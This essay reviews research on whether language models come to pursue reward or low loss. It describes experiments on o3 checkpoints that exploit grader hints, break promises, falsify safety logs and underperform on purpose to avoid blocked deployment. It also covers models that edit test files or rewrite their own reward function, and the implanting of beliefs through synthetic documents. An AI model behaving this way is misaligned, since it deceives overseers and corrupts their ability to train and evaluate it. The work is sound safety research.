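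Some training methods could favor influence seekers directly. One common method limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Suppose a safe action earns just enough return to raise its probability by 20%, while a gamble has an even chance of earning three times as much or nothing. A model that wants high return takes the gamble, because its average return is 1.5 times as high. But winning the gamble still raises its probability by only 20%, so the average increase is 10%. Training would therefore favor a model that cared about its future influence over one that cared about return.

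The return-on-the-action seeker is the closest counterpart to a loss-seeking predictor when each action is a single token. Mallen thinks a model could store most of the reasoning it needs, so it wouldn't have to work out each time how to raise its return. But Mallen still considers this kind of goal somewhat less plausible for single tokens, because a model can do only limited computation for each one.

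This doubt applies more strongly to pretraining, where a model can't write out its thoughts about the score. Pretraining does make one part easier, because the model doesn't have to forecast future rewards. The return on its prediction is the negative of the loss on that token.

Both kinds of goal become ambiguous after training, when there may be no reward or loss. A reward-seeker could act as if it were still in training, or it could act on its other motives whenever it was confident that it wasn't. Training somewhat favors the first, because a model that stops seeking reward when it wrongly thinks training has ended earns less reward. This pressure is weak if nothing during training convinces the model that training has ended. A loss-seeking base model faces the same choice when it continues a user's sentence after training.

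Mallen describes these kinds as idealized and expects real models to have mixed motives. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described current models' misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Others see less of a pattern. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found a set of hacking strategies but only a slight drive to use them. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that training leaves behind a collection of habits, though one reply called this view "empirically wrong".

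### How much depends on the learning algorithm

Turner's argument doesn't cover programs that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because their developers wrote that aim into the program. Value-based methods also choose by predicted reward, but without the search. They train a network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and a program then picks the action with the highest estimate. Such a system aims at predicted reward even if the network inside it has no goals.

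Turner and Gwern disagreed about how far this goes, using the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves with the help of a network that estimates who will win. Turner argued that the network might have learned to value things that usually accompany winning, such as capturing pieces, in which case the whole system wouldn't really aim at reward. Gwern replied that a deeper search corrects the network's mistakes, because it reaches the end of more games and uses their actual results. Programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to secure the win, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Gwern's argument is better for systems that search deeply. Turner's suggestion that the key factor is probably the share of computation spent on search supports this.

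Gwern's more important objection is that a method without planning can still train a network that pursues reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, only one of which pays out at a time. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever because it pays out. If the developers stop training and move the payout to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. But suppose they use the same method to train a network that receives its past rewards as input, and repeatedly move the payout between the levers during training. After training stops, this network can pull the left lever a few times, get nothing and switch to the right one. It has learned a strategy for finding reward, although the training method does no planning and has no model of the levers.

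How many failures the network should tolerate before switching levers depends on how often the levers swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1 in 500. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds are 256 to 499 after four failures and 1,024 to 499 after five, so the network should switch after the fifth. A network that did this would be responding to reward, whatever we say about its motives.

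Pretraining also produces networks that learn from what they have just seen. A language model that reads several pages of a novel predicts the next page better because it has learned the characters' names and the writer's style. But the network with the levers needs its past rewards to learn which lever is good, while a language model can learn everything relevant from the text. Its past losses would add no information, since they can be calculated from its own probabilities and the tokens it has already seen.

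Gwern's lever example also shows why faults in the scoring program would rarely teach a model to seek low loss. In that example, the network receives its rewards as input, so it can detect a change in which lever is rewarded. In pretraining, the network receives the document but not its score. If the program started to count "Lyon" as the right answer, the network could not detect the change unless the fault followed some pattern it could recognize from the text.

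Gwern sees little difference in principle between cross-entropy and the usual reinforcement learning methods as ways of producing agents. On this view, a large enough network can learn to act like an agent from text that agents wrote, and would lose that ability if it had too little data or computation. That may be right about agency, but the goals it would learn from that text are the writers', and few writers want a low cross-entropy loss.

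### When a predictor enters reinforcement learning

Suppose pretraining produced a loss-seeking predictor, and developers then trained it with rewards. Whether its goal survived would depend on how the network had stored it. As described earlier, a network can store a goal directly, or store a pointer and work out what the goal requires. If the goal was to match a particular collection of documents, reinforcement learning would weaken it wherever matching them earned less reward. If the goal was to produce whatever training would score best, the network would already be close to seeking reward and would only have to learn that the scoring had changed.

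This second possibility could affect how quickly reward-seeking develops. In *Physics of RL*, a model that starts out reasoning about reward ten times as often needs about a tenth as many kinds of task before reward-seeking takes over. A network that already considered its score would have this kind of head start. The advantage would probably be small, because a loss-seeking predictor could rely on the stored conclusion that it should give honest probabilities for almost all of pretraining, and that conclusion wouldn't help it guess what a human rater likes.

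Developers could also deliberately preserve the original behavior by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary pretraining, or by penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest both methods for keeping the model capable of general prediction. The same methods would also make any goal of low loss fade more slowly, since they keep rewarding the outputs that goal produced.

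A goal of low loss may never have mattered, however, because a predictor that models its data can become a useful assistant without changing its basic task. Under what Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, reinforcement learning leaves the model a predictor but changes what it predicts, as if a prompt had said that the next reply came from a helpful assistant. A decision transformer shows how a predictor can produce reward-seeking behavior this way. Developers train this type of model on games labeled with the reward the player earned, then ask it to continue a game with a high label. It predicts the moves of a successful player, which doesn't require it to have reward as a goal.

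Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but are uncertain about it for two reasons. First, a base model needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people, and reinforcement learning might start using that machinery to choose the model's own actions. The network could then keep the planning machinery and drop the rest of its prediction of a helpful assistant. Second, describing exactly the right kind of assistant may take more information than storing a simple goal and working out how to earn reward. A prompt can contain that description, but a model trained by reinforcement learning has to store it in its weights.

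Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a similar choice in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure whether the network underneath is like an operating system that only runs the character, or has its own goals and plays the Assistant as a means to them. In a related test, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found only limited signs that the open model Qwen3-32B still acts as a separate predictor of its character.

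A loss-seeking network could fit the second picture, playing the Assistant because it expected that output to score well. But a reward-seeking assistant could also arise in the first picture, if the character itself wanted reward. Turner's stereotype would work this way, and it requires only that the network had learned to predict such a character. The growth in reward-seeking that *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found in OpenAI's o3 could therefore have occurred in either the network or the character.

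## What do experiments show about models aiming at their training signal?

A coding model that aims to help its user and one that aims for a high score will both write working code, as long as the grader rewards it. Researchers can't tell which aim a model has from this behavior alone, and its written reasoning often doesn't settle the question either.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test that asks a model for an odd or an even number, while metadata in the prompt indicates that the grader will reward the opposite kind. The researchers ran it on checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did. It worked out the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very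 hard to read. When they warned that people would review every such case, the late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, in one case after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

Such a model seems to aim only at reward in the current episode. One reader argued that a schemer would never cheat so openly, because that would give it away. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so nothing had taught it that cheating would have bad consequences. In its reasoning, it often concluded that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the behavior. A model with a long-term goal would reason about reward just as often, as a means to that goal. The researcher said of the late checkpoint, "we can't tell what it is."

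### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers taught the model the new belief through *synthetic document finetuning* rather than in the prompt, which a capable model may recognize as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given a prompt in which the grader and the users preferred different styles of code, treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style. For the finetuning, a language model wrote thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers set in a world where some false claim was true, and the researchers trained the model under study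 on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model might simply have copied that AI.

The claims concerned three harmless matters of Python style: whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or let the program fail.

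In early trials, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. It started using them, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. This was a problem because a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might similarly start using them on the assumption that users liked them too.

To rule this out, the researchers taught each model two opposing claims. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

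$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

where logit *r* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit allows a fair comparison between a habit that a model already shows 95% of the time, which can hardly increase, and one it shows half the time.

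To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader supposedly wanted them and the users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. This may be because the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way. Because of that existing lean, changes in the measure are more trustworthy than any single value.

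### What happened to o3

The main experiment covered four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all from before any safety training. The four authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which the researchers included as one that a coding model should care little about. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of authority pair (six), style feature (three) and direction (two), and tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

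The late checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early ones did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the measure changed little. The increase was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a test about breaking promises. Results were mixed on the other two sets used to check the method.

They then replaced the style features with honesty. In the promise test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but to get access to it, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

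| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a high rate before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed that rate, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behavior. We would expect this if the checkpoint had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. A second test, in which a model can falsify a safety log to avoid a penalty, gave a similar result.

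The method also worked on two models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research had produced them using reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both cheated by editing the test files. The model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred list style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one based on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so a habit of editing them can't explain the shift. The models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

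### How far to trust the result

Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing documents, which would exaggerate any preference they already had. The researchers tested this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none adequately explained the change. They also repeated one finetuning run five times with different samples of documents, and the results stayed within six points of each other. But the samples overlapped by more than 80%, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

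The most serious weakness is that the evidence of growth over training comes from one run of one model family on short programming tasks. A model may also fail to recall what the documents taught it, especially in complicated tasks. A result of zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't aim to satisfy its grader or that it didn't learn or recall what the documents taught.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about implanted beliefs. Models that learn to cheat on their tasks sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The paper reports a failed attempt to prevent this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers because it helps them find faults in their tests. One reading is that the model could recite the belief without being much affected by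 it. But the study mixed ordinary web text into the training and marked the synthetic documents with a special prefix. The o3 experiment did neither, because both make a new belief less likely to come up in later tasks, so its implanted beliefs may have had a stronger effect.

The definition of reward-seeking is also broad. It includes models that care about approval from a test or a deployment monitor as well as those that care about reward in training, and it doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it for some other purpose.

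### Models that write about their graders

Other evidence comes from models whose beliefs nobody has altered. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the same part of o3's training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario a model has been given. For example, a model asked to fix a bug is metagaming if it starts reasoning about hidden tests.

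Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning, both on tests of ability and on tests of good behavior. On the tests of good behavior, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. The model increasingly used odd words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it.

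Many of the tests came from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI about training models not to scheme. In one test, a model privately fills in a survey about its goals, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse it upgrades if the answers seem power-seeking. While deciding what to tell the board, the late checkpoint wrote "we only care about grade for this conversation." The paper includes long transcripts of this kind. Its appendix also reports that the released o3 sometimes answered questions badly on purpose when a high score would have prevented its deployment, and that this persisted through many variations of the test.

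These transcripts show that the models thought about grading, but not why they behaved as they did. In the survey test, reasoning about reward increased during training, while the rate of false answers ended about where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the reason for the bad behavior is "not directly interpretable" from the reasoning. In the test about answering badly on purpose, the model's talk of evaluation increased when a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

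Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases in the test about falsifying a log, and the falsification itself fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test about answering badly on purpose, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the bad answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large drop in metagaming in the log test is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, where Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

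*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reviews similar evidence from Anthropic's models. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8's internals during reinforcement learning and found signs that it was representing a grader in about 5% of episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such hidden reasoning increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward. The suppression result is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation was helping the model score well.

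*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether all this amounts to pursuing reward. The post distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from a flexible pursuit of reward. Claude Opus, for instance, will readily agree that a user dislikes exaggerated reports of success and then keep producing them. If the model were trying to please anyone, the user's complaint should have changed its behavior, so this looks like a reflex. That explains this behavior well, but it doesn't explain the o3 results, because a reflex would not have changed when the documents changed what the grader supposedly preferred. The post accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of models' everyday misbehavior this explains.

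### Tampering with the reward itself

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an older experiment, had a different result. Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of tasks with graders it could exploit, starting with flattery. To see whether the model would go on to more serious cheating, the researchers gave it access in the last task to a file containing its own reward function. By Turner's count, it altered the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for the view that training doesn't produce models that aim for the reward signal.

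It is good evidence about that model and about the strictest kind of reward-seeking, where a model rewrites its own score, but the model tested was much weaker than today's models.

Later models aim far more of their behavior at graders. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some checkpoints of o3 looked for the grading script and read it in up to a third of cases. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. Its rate of cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in the same setup. In most of these cases, the models were trying to learn what the grader rewards. Redwood's two cheating models went further by editing the test files, which comes close to tampering with the reward.

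### Aims that come from the text

The experiments so far concern reinforcement learning, but pretraining can also shape how a model acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of training text about AIs makes a difference. They compared four models that differed only in the text about AI they trained on. All four had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on about 550 billion tokens with the same kind of loss.

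The first model trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on the same text after a filter replaced documents that discussed AI or described menacing intelligent machines with others from the same collection. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents showed AIs misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed AIs facing the same temptations and behaving well.

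Tice and colleagues then gave each model more than 4,000 short scenarios and asked what an AI assistant would do, with two answers to choose from, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers took some scenarios from articles and others from textbooks, but had written artificial documents only for the ones from articles. The textbook scenarios therefore show whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

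| Training text | Misaligned answers, article scenarios | Misaligned answers, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Its effect also carried over to the textbook scenarios, while the small effect of the bad examples didn't.

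All four models then had the same further training as assistants. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model whose earlier training text included well-behaved AIs still gave misaligned answers less often than the one trained on ordinary web text (9% versus 34%). Surprisingly, the model whose text included badly behaved AIs also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because behavior is easier to train away when a model can already recognize it.

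The timing of the documents mattered less than their content. The assistant gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of base training, and 13.2% of the time when they added them throughout. The models also became slightly less capable, with average scores on seven standard tests falling by two to four points.

All four models were trained with the same loss function but had to predict different behavior, so the loss function can't explain why they answered so differently. To lower its loss on a story about an honest AI, the network had to learn that AIs in such stories are honest, and it drew on this when asked what an AI assistant would do. A base model's apparent aims can therefore come from how its training text describes AIs. Text about AIs that crave reward could likewise make a model appear to seek reward, which is how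 Turner's stereotype would work.

The result is weaker evidence about the underlying network's goals. A loss-seeking predictor would also give different answers after training on different text, since the text changes which answer it predicts. The test only asked models to choose between two written answers, not to act. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't try reinforcement learning afterward. They found that the good examples didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

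### What base models know about themselves

None of the results about graders shows what a pure predictor aims at, because those models had also undergone reinforcement learning. The change in o3 during reinforcement learning suggests that much of its focus on graders developed after pretraining, though the earliest checkpoint in the experiment had already gone through some reinforcement learning.

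For a base model to aim at low loss, it would have to know that it is a model in training and use that knowledge when it predicts. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested part of this on the base models GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. They invented seven chatbots and trained the models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then addressed a question to Pangolin and checked whether the reply was in German.

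The models often succeeded when the training text contained 300 paraphrases of each description, but failed when it repeated the same description many times. Larger models did better. Some also succeeded at a harder version in which the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. A base model can therefore act on something it has only read about. A loss-seeking predictor would have to do the same with what it had read about loss functions.

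But Berglund and colleagues thought that base models at the time didn't know they were language models. A person with amnesia could read their own biography without realizing it was about them, and a model could likewise know a lot about language models without applying any of it to itself. Berglund and colleagues considered it plausible that larger models would come to apply this knowledge to themselves, because doing so would make their picture of the world more accurate even if it didn't improve their predictions. There is little reason to expect gradient descent to produce this change, except as a side effect of learning things that do improve predictions.

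More recent studies have used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that a model is being tested. They compared the model's hidden states on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", and scored other prompts using the difference. Even in the base models, this score could partly separate test questions from real conversations, and did so better after the first stage of assistant training. But the base models almost never mentioned being tested. A judge found some sign of it in 0.5% to 0.9% of their answers, compared with 3% to 4% after that first stage.

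This is weak evidence that a base model knows its own situation. Exam questions and chats are different kinds of text, and a model has to tell them apart to predict either one well. The score could reflect that ability even if the model doesn't know that it is the one being tested.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model wrote about being tested at different stages of training. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of its reasoning on safety questions contained such a remark. The rate rose sharply when developers trained the model on example answers, probably because it was learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the examples and mentioned being tested in 21% of its answers to a sample of safety questions. The rate fell in the next stage and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average. Nobody has traced the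 cause of that last rise, because the developers haven't released the answers the model wrote during that stage.

Asking a model about itself is not a reliable alternative. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' descriptions of themselves are generic and that nothing in training selects for accurate ones. For example, a base model that correctly explains how developers train base models might be repeating what a textbook says.

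### Can a base model sense its own loss?

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, came closest to studying the quantity that pretraining minimizes. They studied how models react to surprise, measured by how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction, which is the loss on that token. They found that the hidden states of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B contain an orderly pattern that tracks this surprise. This weakens Mikulik's argument that a network has no direct access to its score, since a base model keeps some record of how well it has just predicted.

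This record is useful for ordinary prediction, because text that has just been surprising is likely to stay hard to predict. When G. and Lindsey made the base model write its most likely tokens, so that the text contained few surprises, it became more and more confident. When they had it sample tokens at its usual probabilities, its uncertainty stayed roughly constant. If the model had been trying to make its own text easy to predict, we might have expected its uncertainty to fall there too. This is only a hint that it wasn't trying to, since a loss-seeking predictor that believed it was still in pretraining would assume that it couldn't change the text.

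G. and Lindsey mainly tested whether models recognize their own writing. Assistant models were more confident when reading their own answers than other models' answers to the same questions. In the largest models, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. Base models showed almost no difference, and in Olmo 3 the difference appeared only after the first stage of assistant training. G. and Lindsey's explanation is that a model in pretraining is never exposed to the effects of its outputs, so recognizing them doesn't help it.

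### A test that would separate the two predictors

None of these studies shows whether a base model uses knowledge of its training to lower its loss. No published test appears to distinguish a predictor that seeks low loss from one that models the data. The contrastive-belief method could be adapted to do this by teaching a base model false facts about how developers selected and scored its training text.

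Researchers could train a base model on artificial documents claiming that most recipe websites use grams, that the company that collected the model's training text kept mainly recipes in ounces, and that a faulty scoring program counted "cups" as the right answer whatever the recipe said. They could then give the model a recipe that breaks off just before a unit of measurement.

| Unit the model favors | What this suggests |
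|---|---|
| Grams | It predicts what websites contain |
| Ounces | It predicts the text that its developers collected |
| Cups | It aims at whatever output would have the lowest loss |

The claim about the fault is essential, as in the "Lyon" example. Without it, both a loss-seeking predictor and a data-modeling predictor whose "camera" is the training collection would favor ounces.

As in the o3 experiment, the researchers would swap the claims. Three copies of the model would each learn a different pairing of units and claims, so that every unit appeared in each role once. This would cancel out any general preference for grams, or any effect of merely reading the word "cups" often. The researchers could read the probabilities directly from the base model instead of collecting written answers. If "cups" had a probability of 0.3 in the copy that had learned that the fault favored it, and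 0.2 in the other two, the difference would be about 0.54 logits.

A result of zero would be hard to interpret, since the base model might not have realized that the documents were about itself. The researchers could test the method on another copy trained as described earlier, with documents that announce scoring faults that really occur. If the method didn't detect an effect in that copy, it couldn't be trusted to find one in an ordinary base model.

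Even then, a loss-seeking model that had detected that its training was over might have no reason to write "cups", so the researchers could mistake it for a data-modeling model. They would need to test it on text that looked just like its training data.
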